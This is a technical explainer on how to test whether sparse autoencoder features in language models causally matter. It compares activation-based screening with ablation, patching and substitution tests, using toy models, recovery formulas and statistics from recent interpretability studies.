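# How to tell which sparse autoencoder features causally matter: fingerprint screening and substitution tests

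## Sparse autoencoder features and what it means for one to matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can read. These parts are called features, or latents in many papers. One autoencoder can hold millions of features, and for any given behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, most have no effect. Anyone who wants to explain or change the behaviour has to find the few features that affect it.

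There are two broad ways to test whether a feature matters. Fingerprint screening examines features one at a time, using a record (the fingerprint) of when each feature fires or how the output changes when someone edits it. Substitution tests run the model with a chosen set of features supplied and measure how much of the behaviour returns. The two can disagree, partly because they test different claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns that a feature may predict sentiment, be useful for steering it, or be part of how the model itself computes it, and that each of these needs its own test.

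### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is called the activation, written h. Researchers often read it from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Individual neurons, the entries of h, tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and some of the directions have to overlap. Their smallest examples include three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength t, projecting h onto each direction and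 setting negative results to zero gives exactly t for that feature and zero for the other two. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and h is zero, the same as when no feature is active. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once, which is why the autoencoder has to be sparse.

An SAE tries to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained, the encoder computes a value for each feature i:

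z_i = ReLU(w_i · h + c_i)

Here w_i and c_i are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions d_i plus a constant b:

ĥ = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … = b + Dz

D is the matrix whose columns are the directions. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of z_i times the length of d_i. (The length has to be there. Without it, training could shrink every z_i and lengthen every d_i to match, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.)

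Templeton and colleagues trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model released in 2024. The autoencoders had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest autoencoder fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of that autoencoder's features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

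This training objective does not include the model's output. It rewards a dictionary for reconstructing h sparsely, regardless of how later layers use h. It also does not guarantee that the dictionary entries are the model's own units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

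### The part the autoencoder misses

Some of h is always left over. Writing e for this reconstruction error gives the exact identity

h = b + Dz + e

The error can be large. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that it made up 1–15% of the variance for its autoencoders, which were trained on a small language model, Pythia-70M. Templeton and colleagues' figure allows for up to 35%.

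This matters as soon as somebody edits a feature. Let z′ be the feature values after the edit. One could hand the rest of the model b + Dz′, the decoded version of the new values, but that also deletes e. The alternative is to put the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The second form moves the activation only along the directions of the edited features and leaves everything else where it was.

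A small example shows the difference between keeping and dropping the reconstruction error. Take h = (5, 2), with b = 0 and a single active feature of direction (1, 0) and value 4. The reconstruction is (4, 0) and the error is (1, 2). Suppose the rest of the model adds the two entries, so the original output is 7. Setting the feature to zero while keeping the error gives (1, 2) and an output of 3, so the feature contributed 4. Setting it to zero and dropping the error gives (0, 0) and an output of 0, so the feature seems to account for all 7. Dropping the error lowers the output to 4 even in a null edit, which changes no feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend null edits for this reason. With the error kept, a null edit returns the original activation exactly, so any change in output shows damage unrelated to the feature.

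Dropping the error does damage real models. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors of their residual-stream autoencoders, the model's performance on a grammar task collapsed. Removing the errors at the attention and MLP outputs (the two kinds of sublayer inside a layer) did less harm. Experiments that drop the error can still be informative, but their baseline has to be the model running on unedited reconstructions. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) uses this kind of design, replacing the activation with its reconstruction and fixing one feature at a chosen value.

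When an edit keeps the autoencoder's error e, any part of a concept that the autoencoder failed to capture stays in e and still influences the output. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as another component of the model and measure its effect alongside those of the features. The edited activation h′ may also be one the model would never produce by itself.

### Why a feature can fire on a concept and do nothing

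A feature affects a behaviour only if later layers use its direction to produce that behaviour. The encoder's value z_i does not show whether they do. For example, when a model adds two numbers from a French passage, a "French" feature may well fire reliably, but removing it might not change the model's answer.

Interpretability researchers faced this problem before SAEs existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from a layer's activations. They found many properties this way, but it remained unclear what finding a property in the activations proves. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the standard answer, which is that success in decoding a linguistic property does not guarantee that the property plays a causal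 role in the model's predictions. Changing the activations can provide evidence that it does. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a probe to predict whether a subject was singular or plural, then used it to adjust the activations in sentences where the model had chosen the wrong verb. Accuracy went up, which is a reason to think the model uses that information.

An SAE feature also has two separate parts. The encoder weights w_i determine when the feature fires, and the decoder direction d_i determines what it adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these as separate operations, either of which may be interpretable without the other. A feature might change which earlier words the model attends to while matching no recognisable word at its input or output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an autoencoder, trained on toy data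 with known true features, whose learned directions matched those features with a precision of 1.00. It cautions that such a match is only correlational, because a direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present.

Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two claims about each feature they interpreted. The first was specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. They tested this by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well passages matched the concept, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The second was that the feature influences behaviour, which can't be established by reading passages.

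### Three ways to edit a feature

The error-keeping formula covers all the usual edits, which differ in the choice of z′.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, usually by setting its value to zero. Ablating feature i at one token changes the activation from h to h − z_i d_i, which has no effect if the feature's value was already zero. Some researchers instead set the value to its average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to the input but keeps the feature's typical level.

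Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, giving h + αd_i, whether or not the feature was active. The experimenter has to choose α, and a large enough α can push the activation far outside its normal range. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it has no strength to tune.

Patching gives the feature the value it took in another run. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with two inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first input, force one component to the value it had on the second, and record how far m moves:

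indirect effect = m(first input, component patched) − m(first input)

A component that carries grammatical number should move m towards "are". An advantage of patching is that the model really produced the patched value, though on a different input. Using two inputs also narrows the search, since patching a feature that has the same value in both runs cannot have an effect. Many candidates still remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example differed between the two inputs in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

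An edit can also remove one feature and insert another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts a well-known example in which a model was about to answer "Austin". Researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead.

### Necessity, sufficiency and recovery

A set of features is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without them, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when only they are supplied. Both terms are weaker here than in logic. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model may have a second route to the same answer, so removing a feature it uses may not change the answer. A set is sufficient in a particular context, with the rest of the network still running.

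Papers also differ in how strict their criteria are. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts features as sufficient if adding their direction improves a model's reasoning in a language it handles poorly, and as necessary if suppressing them hurts its reasoning in a language it handles well. It also requires specificity, meaning that matched random features should not have the same effects. Requiring an improvement is much looser than requiring the whole behaviour to return, and the paper itself describes the sufficiency as partial.

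Functional recovery puts a number on how much returns. Choose a metric m, such as the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. Let m(full) be its average in the intact model, m(baseline) its average with all the candidate features ablated, and m(S) its average with only the set S left in place. Then

R(S) = (m(S) − m(baseline)) / (m(full) − m(baseline))

If the intact model scores 4.0, the ablated model 1.0 and the model with S alone 3.4, then R(S) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so S recovers 80% of the lost score. Marks and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness and use mean ablation as the baseline. They also compute it for everything outside S, where the ideal value is zero. If the remaining components still recover most of the behaviour, S was not necessary.

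R is a ratio of differences, so it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It rises above 1 when S leaves out features that work against the behaviour, and falls below 0 when S alone does worse than the baseline. R also depends on the kind of ablation. Setting ablated features to zero instead of their averages changes m(baseline) and usually m(S), so an R of 0.8 under zero ablation is a different finding from an R of 0.8 under mean ablation.

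### Fingerprints and substitution tests

An activation fingerprint is a feature's pattern of firing across inputs, summarised as a score for how well it tracks a behaviour or concept. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) computes fingerprints by averaging each feature's value over three pools of prompts with their completions, and ranking features by how much the first pool's average differs from the other two.

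A feature's effect fingerprint is the pattern of output changes caused by editing the feature across inputs, either measured directly or estimated from gradients. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an early form, which ablates one feature at a token and records the change in the model's score for every word in its vocabulary, at that token and later ones. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removes the same feature in many contexts and studies the resulting set of changes. Hoang finds that few features push the output in one consistent direction.

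A substitution test replaces activations or feature values with those from a chosen set of features, then checks whether the behaviour persists or returns. The usual score is functional recovery.

None of these names is standard. In *TokenPrint* (2026), a fingerprint identifies a whole language model by the words its intermediate layers favour on a fixed list of prompts, and is used to trace which models descend from which. "Substitution" has several senses. Shi and colleagues use "functional substitution" for replacing h with its full reconstruction, which tests the entire dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses the word for a surrogate for the original model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests another kind of replacement, in which ablating a feature from one autoencoder is replaced by ablating a matching feature from a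 second.

The different names refer to three questions we can ask about a feature, such as a supposed "plural subject" feature. Does it track the behaviour, firing on "The teachers" but not on "The teacher"? Does editing it change the output, so that ablating it makes the model less likely to predict "are"? Does supplying it restore the behaviour when the other features are set to their averages? A feature that passes one of these tests may still fail the next. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most selective features often don't have the largest causal effects.

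Answering yes to all three questions can still mislead about how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct a case with three coordinates, in which the output is the second plus the third. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is 0 for both inputs. Patching the value of a feature with direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as A's. The feature distinguishes the inputs, and patching it restores the whole difference in output. Yet in the unedited model that difference comes entirely from the third coordinate, which the patch doesn't change.

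## Why the tests can rank the same features differently

Tests of a feature can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake, and a toy model with four features is enough to show why. Let a, b, c and d be the features' values, and let the output be

y = 4 · min(1, a + b) · d

Suppose y measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". Feature a fires on a plural noun ("teachers") and feature b on a plural determiner ("those"). Either cue is enough for the model, so the formula caps their sum at 1. Feature d fires when a verb should come next. Feature c fires on words ending in "s", and the formula omits it because no later layer uses it.

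On prompts with the behaviour, such as "Those teachers", all four features equal 1 and y is 4. On prompts without it, such as "That teacher", a, b, c and y are 0, while d is still 1.

The table below gives the results of three tests. The activation contrast is a feature's average value on prompts with the behaviour minus its average on prompts without it. The ablation column gives the drop in y from setting that feature alone to zero on "Those teachers". The patching column gives the share of the gap of 4 restored by copying that feature's value from "Those teachers" into a run on "That teacher".

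| Feature | Activation contrast | Loss from ablating it alone | Recovery from patching it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (plural noun) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| b (plural determiner) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| c (final "s") | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| d (verb comes next) | 0 | 4 | 0% |

All twelve numbers are exact, so neither sampling noise nor reconstruction error affects the rankings. Ranking by contrast puts d last, while ranking by ablation puts it first. Features a and b seem to matter completely or not at all, depending on whether the researcher adds or removes them.

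### A passenger

Feature c is a passenger, meaning it is active whenever the behaviour occurs but has no effect on the output. Activation contrast can't distinguish it from a and b, because all three have the same values on every prompt. Without editing the model, someone with a record of activations and outputs would have equal reason to credit any of the three with the behaviour.

Collecting more prompts like these wouldn't help. Suppose the formula for y had an extra term, 10(a − c). Since a and c are equal on all the prompts, the term is always zero, and every activation, output and correlation stays the same. But ablating c on "Those teachers" would now raise y from 4 to 14. The recorded data therefore can't distinguish a model where ablating c does nothing from one where it has the largest effect of any feature.

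Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this for an edit's first-order effect, which is the effect the model's gradient predicts. If the average edit points outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary, the record is compatible with any value of that effect, positive or negative. In the toy model, a, b and c rise together, so the activations vary in only one direction, and an edit to c alone falls outside it. Real prompt sets can have the same problem. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them.

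The proof concerns what we can guarantee from activation records without further assumptions about the model. These records may still lead us to the right feature much of the time, although Guo and colleagues measured large disagreements in trained models.

Different prompts can expose a passenger. "That bus" ends in "s" but is singular, so c is 1, a and b are 0, and y is 0. If half the prompts without the behaviour were like this, c's average on them would rise to 0.5 and its contrast would fall to 0.5, below that of a and b. But the researcher has to think of the confusion first, so some passengers may go undetected.

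### Redundant features

Ablating a on "Those teachers" leaves b at 1, so min(1, a + b) is still 1 and y is still 4. Ablating b alone also leaves y at 4. Ablating both lowers y to 0, so together they account for the whole behaviour even though their individual effects sum to zero.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one rock at a time implies that neither rock broke it. Ablating features one at a time can miss causes for the same reason.

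Testing sets of features solves the problem in principle, but there are too many sets to test. The 10,700 candidate features in the previous section's Gemma-2-2B example form about 57 million pairs and far more triples.

Greedy search takes less compute. It ablates features in turn and leaves each one ablated if the output barely changes. If the search starts with a, it finds no loss and discards a. Ablating b then causes a loss of 4, so the search keeps b. If it started with b, it would keep a. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse this pattern as an OR gate, where either input is enough, and note that the order of the search affects which input is kept. They also argue that gradient estimates taken on the original prompt miss both inputs.

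In the toy model, the gradient of y with respect to a is 4d when a + b is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. This gradient is 0 on "Those teachers", where a + b is 2, and 4 on "That teacher". The gradient with respect to d is 4 on "Those teachers" and 0 on "That teacher". Gradients from prompts with the behaviour thus reproduce the ablation column of the table, and gradients from prompts without it reproduce the patching column. But they can't replace a test of a and b together. On "That teacher", the gradients predict a gain of 4 from patching each feature, or 8 for the pair, but patching both gives a gain of 4.

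Gradients also help explain why predictions based on activations fail. A straight line fitted to y against a, using equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, has a slope of 4. It therefore predicts that ablating a will lower y by 4 on "Those teachers" and by nothing on "That teacher", where a is already zero. The predicted average drop is 2, but the true average is 0. Guo and colleagues derive an exact breakdown of such errors. Half of this one arises because b rises and falls with a, so the slope includes b's effect. The other half arises because ablation changes a only on prompts where a is active, and y is insensitive to a on those prompts. The line for c gives the same prediction, but its entire error arises because the slope includes the effects of a and b.

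A redundant component can also be a backup that becomes active only when another component fails. Philosophers call this preemption. In the rock-throwing story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads in a language model that take over a task when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do it. The backup is usually partial. In one study the paper cites, it made up about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a component with an effect of 4 would show a loss of 1.2, which lowers the component's rank but doesn't hide its effect entirely.

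It is less clear how often full redundancy occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, which makes each component detectable. Chen and colleagues later reported OR gates among the connections between components of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if restoring it mattered but corrupting it didn't, so their finding that removing one such connection had little effect nearly follows from the definition. Better evidence of redundancy is that the connections into an OR gate came almost exclusively from components that earlier research had assigned the same function.

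*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit that separated grammatical words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to training having spread the distinction redundantly over many units, and recommends ablating the direction they share. An SAE feature is already a direction, so ablating one may avoid some of this problem. But Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an autoencoder can also split one concept across several features, so ablating one of them leaves the others in place.

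Some methods can detect a redundant feature without trying every set. Mueller recommends ablating active features and injecting inactive ones, and counting a feature as a cause if either edit has an effect. In the toy model, this picks out a, b and d, and leaves out c. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) exposes the joint effect of a component and its backup either by patching them together or by holding the backup fixed. With b held at zero, ablating a has the full effect of 4.

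Some philosophers build this idea into the definition of a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one such definition, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. Features a and d together produce y = 4 with everything else at zero, and removing either one brings y to 0, so both are causes. Feature b is also a cause, because it is a necessary element of the sufficient set of b and d. Feature c is not a cause, because it isn't necessary in any sufficient set.

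### A constant precondition

Feature d has the value 1 on every prompt, so its contrast is zero and patching it from one prompt into another changes nothing. But removing the feature eliminates the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this limit of patching with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that handle which leader is named, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

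The result for d depends just as much on what "ablation" means. Setting d to zero causes a drop of 4. Replacing it with its value on "That teacher", which many researchers would also call an ablation, causes no drop. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement in trained language models. When it tested every subset of a small group of neurons, setting them to zero gave completely different results from replacing them with values from other inputs.

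Which replacement is better depends partly on what counts as a feature's normal state. Heimersheim and Nanda say that zero has no special meaning for activations in general. Mueller makes an exception for SAE features, whose default value is zero. Zero is a fair default for a feature that rarely fires, but d is never zero on these prompts, so ablating it puts the model in a state that none of them produces.

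Whether d "matters" also depends on the question. Because d is the same on both prompts, it doesn't help explain why the model prefers "are" on only one of them. But a full list of what the model needs to produce "are" has to include d.

### The quantity behind each test

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers should state their estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. (An estimator is a procedure for approximating that quantity from data.) Write z⁺ for the feature values on a prompt with the behaviour and z⁻ for those on a matching prompt without it. The three columns of the table then have these estimands for feature i:

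- Activation contrast: the average of z⁺_i − z⁻_i.
- Ablation loss: the average of y(z⁺) − y(z⁺ with feature i set to 0).
- Patching recovery: the average of y(z⁻ with feature i set to z⁺_i) − y(z⁻), divided by the average of y(z⁺) − y(z⁻).

The contrast uses y only to sort the prompts, while the ablation loss and the patching recovery both measure changes in y. Ablation starts at z⁺, where the sum a + b is above its cap, so removing one cue does not change y. Patching starts at z⁻, where adding one cue produces the full change in y. Each test correctly measures a different quantity, so more data would not make their results agree.

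The quantity being estimated also depends on the baseline. Suppose a researcher sets only some features to their "Those teachers" values and the rest either to zero or to their "That teacher" values. Functional recovery under each baseline is as follows:

| Features supplied | Others set to zero | Others at their "That teacher" values |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0% | 100% |
| a and b | 0% | 100% |
| d | 0% | 0% |
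| a and d | 100% | 100% |

When all the other features are set to zero, supplying a recovers nothing, because d is zero. When they are set to their "That teacher" values, d is already 1, so supplying a recovers everything. The claim that "a is sufficient" is therefore incomplete without the values of the other features.

Using averages as the baseline can cause a different problem. Over equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, a and b each average 0.5, so their sum reaches the cap of 1. The baseline output is then 4, the same as the full model's, which leaves no gap to recover and makes recovery undefined.

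The ranking also depends on whether one feature or a set is tested, and on whether the set is kept or removed. The smallest sets that preserve the behaviour when every other feature is set to zero are {a, d} and {b, d}. The smallest set whose removal destroys it is {d}. Chen and colleagues show that this holds for circuits in general. A minimal set that preserves the behaviour needs only one input of each OR gate, while a minimal set whose removal destroys it needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate (where every input is required). Searching for the smallest set therefore favours different features under the two tests.

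Changing the comparison prompts can even leave all three tests unable to distinguish a plural cue that the model uses from a passenger. If "Thank you very" replaces "That teacher", all four features are zero in the comparison prompt, because nothing is plural and no verb is due. Patching a alone now recovers nothing, since d is missing. Features a and c then both have a contrast of 1, an ablation loss of 0 and a recovery of 0%. Patching pairs can distinguish them, because a with d recovers 100% and c with d recovers 0%.

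In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) defines a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, which makes the score's dependence on both explicit. In one experiment, he built simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, swapped some internal values between pairs of images, and checked whether the simplified and original networks still gave the same answer. One simplified version agreed with the original about 98% of the time when he swapped each value with probability 0.1 and about 56% of the time when the probability was 0.5, and neither figure is the "true" score.

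How a test averages recovery across prompt pairs can also change what it measures. Asiaee computes recovery for each pair, limits it to between 0 and 1, and then averages. If two pairs have the same gap and recoveries of 160% and 40%, his formula gives 70%, while dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 100%. That 100% looks like full recovery, although one pair overshot the gap and the other closed only 40% of it.

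Joshi and colleagues also distinguish questions by the kind of evidence they need, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational questions are about whether two things occur together, which is what the activation contrast measures. Interventional questions are about the average effect of an edit. Counterfactual questions are about one particular case, such as whether the model would still have preferred "are" on this prompt without feature a. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This may be too pessimistic for such a narrow question because, as Mueller points out, a researcher has full control of a neural network and can rerun the same prompt with any value changed. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. Without feature a, the toy model still prefers "are" if b keeps its value, but not if b is held at zero.

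Papers often don't make clear which of these questions they have answered. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of those verbs may just be convention. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten papers had a section setting out the assumptions behind their causal claims, and none did. They picked the ten by hand, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such sections are in the field.

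A well-defined estimand may not identify a unique mechanism. With everything else set to zero, a and d together recover 100% of the behaviour, and so do b and d. A researcher who found only a and d could report the recovery correctly but would be wrong to call them the mechanism for "are". Joshi and colleagues describe this as a gap between existence and uniqueness. Closing it requires testing whether the behaviour can also arise without the features already found.

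## Screening features by when they activate

Contrastive screening compares how each feature fires on text that shows a behaviour and on text that doesn't, then ranks all the features by the difference. The ranking doesn't separate features the model uses from those that only correlate with the behaviour, but scoring every feature only requires running a few hundred texts through the model once.

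### Scoring a dictionary

The researcher first collects two sets of texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took 1,000 texts from a dataset of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and 1,000 from general web text. The researcher can also divide texts by whether the model gets them right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts to complete. For example, if John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They compared the 61 prompts the model got wrong with the 239 it got right.

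A feature has a value at every token, but the scores need one value per text. Ma and colleagues take the maximum, a_i(x) = max_t z_i(x, t), where t runs over the tokens of text x. Moghadasi and Ghaderi average over the last three tokens before the answer. Taking a maximum or a mean can give very different values. For example, a feature that fires once, at strength 10, in a 64-token text has a maximum of 10 and a mean of about 0.16 over the whole text. Longer texts have more chances to contain a high value, so maximums are only comparable between texts of similar length. Ma and colleagues cut their texts to 64 tokens.

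The simplest score is the previous section's activation contrast, the difference between a_i's averages on the two sets. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) sets negative differences to zero and divides the rest by the largest, which gives scores from 0 to 1. A raw difference favours features that happen to take large values. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the feature's typical spread:

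d_i = (ā_i⁺ − ā_i⁻) / s_i

s_i² = ((n⁺ − 1)(s_i⁺)² + (n⁻ − 1)(s_i⁻)²) / (n⁺ + n⁻ − 2)

The plus and minus signs mark texts with and without the behaviour, ā is an average, n is a number of texts, and s_i⁺ and s_i⁻ are standard deviations.

ROC-AUC uses only the order of the values. It is the probability that a random text with the behaviour has a higher value than a random text without it, counting a tie as half. A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. ROC-AUC equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard measure for comparing two groups by rank, divided by the number of pairs with one text from each group. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses U to find image features that match known traits of butterflies.

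Other scores consider only whether the feature fired. If f⁺ and f⁻ are the shares of texts in which it exceeds a small threshold, Ma and colleagues' frequency ratio is

(f⁺ + 0.01) / (f⁻ + 0.01)

where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, instead computes how much information the firing of a feature gives about which set a text came from:

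I_i = H((f⁺ + f⁻)/2) − ½H(f⁺) − ½H(f⁻)

Here H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f), which makes the unit bits.

These scores can rank two ordinary features differently. Suppose a rare feature fires at strength 10 on 20% of the texts with the behaviour and never on the others. A common feature fires on every text, averaging 5 on texts with the behaviour and 4 on texts without it. Its values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each set.

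| Score | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2 | 1 |
| Cohen's d | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Frequency ratio | 21 | 1 |
| Information from firing | 0.11 bits | 0 bits |

Cohen's d and ROC-AUC rank the common feature higher, while the other three scores rank the rare one higher. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues ranked features by d, ROC-AUC and frequency ratio in turn and found that the three top-100 lists overlapped substantially. However, every candidate had to pass the same minimum d and ROC-AUC whichever score they ranked by, so the lists had less room to differ.

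It is also possible to make the comparison within each text, which removes differences in topic or length between the two sets. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, studied a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. For each string, they compared a feature's average on the tokens of a chemical fragment with its average on the other tokens:

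score = (μ_in − μ_out) / (σ_all + ε) · √(p(1 − p))

Here σ_all is the feature's standard deviation over the string, p is the fraction of tokens inside the fragment, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the formula is the ordinary correlation between the feature's value and whether the token belongs to the fragment. Varadi and colleagues used it to choose features for manual inspection. One of these features fired on fluorine atoms attached to aromatic carbons but only weakly on other fluorine atoms.

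### Correcting for thousands of comparisons

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested 24,576 features, so some would score well by luck. Even if none were related to failure, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,229.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.000002. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's method, which is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24,576, the next smallest with 0.05/24,575, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of getting any false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass, so it usually passes more of them. *VFUSE* (2026) applies it to 12,288 features to look for signs of virulence in protein-structure models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred the stricter standard because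 a person would have to interpret every feature that passed.

In the experiment, 146 features passed the screen. The top one had a d of 2.93 and an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. It fired almost only on the 45 prompts in which John gave someone "the keys". GPT-2 small got 42 of those wrong, compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature therefore tracked a word that happened to appear in prompts the model got wrong, and setting the feature to zero didn't restore the right answers.

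Corrections for multiple comparisons can't remove a confound like this because the association isn't due to chance. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the "keys" prompts, only five features passed. They also generated four new sets of prompts. The model still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in each set, but a different feature ranked first each time.

Good prediction isn't evidence for the features either, because a classifier using the raw activation predicted failure about as well (ROC-AUC 0.929) as one using the top 100 features (0.927).

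### Do the top features track reasoning?

Ma and colleagues required each feature to have a d of at least 0.3, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01, then kept the 100 features with the highest d. In each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the top 100 had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference by conventional standards.

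The lists depended heavily on the choice of texts. Replacing the mathematics dataset with one of general questions and step-by-step answers kept only 11 to 32 of the 100 features on the list for each of the six Gemma model-layer pairs tested.

A high d means only that a feature fires more on reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues add two conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It shouldn't fire on ordinary text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, and it should keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning.

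Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features that track phrases. Suppose reasoning texts share a cue, such as the word "wait", that contributes a strength of 1 in one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, at about 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty shrinks every value by a fixed amount, say 0.25, and sets values smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, while less than 1% of the rest remains (measured by squared strength). Ma and colleagues prove that this remaining share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The proof assumes an ideal dictionary, so it doesn't establish that trained autoencoders behave this way.

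In their first experiment, they injected trigger tokens into ordinary text. For each candidate feature, they found the words and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these, such as three single tokens, into 64-token passages of web text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, computed Cohen's d between 500 passages with the insertion and 500 without for each, and kept the largest value. They called a feature token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was at least 0.5, weakly token-driven if it was at least 0.2, and context-dependent if it was lower.

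Between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes, depending on the combination. Over all 14 combinations, the total was 1,036 of 1,400 candidates (74%), but only 614 (44%) reached the 0.8 threshold. These totals include repeats because the two datasets sometimes selected the same feature. The effect was weaker in two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the share in the three classes fell as low as 43% and at most 8% of candidates reached 0.8.

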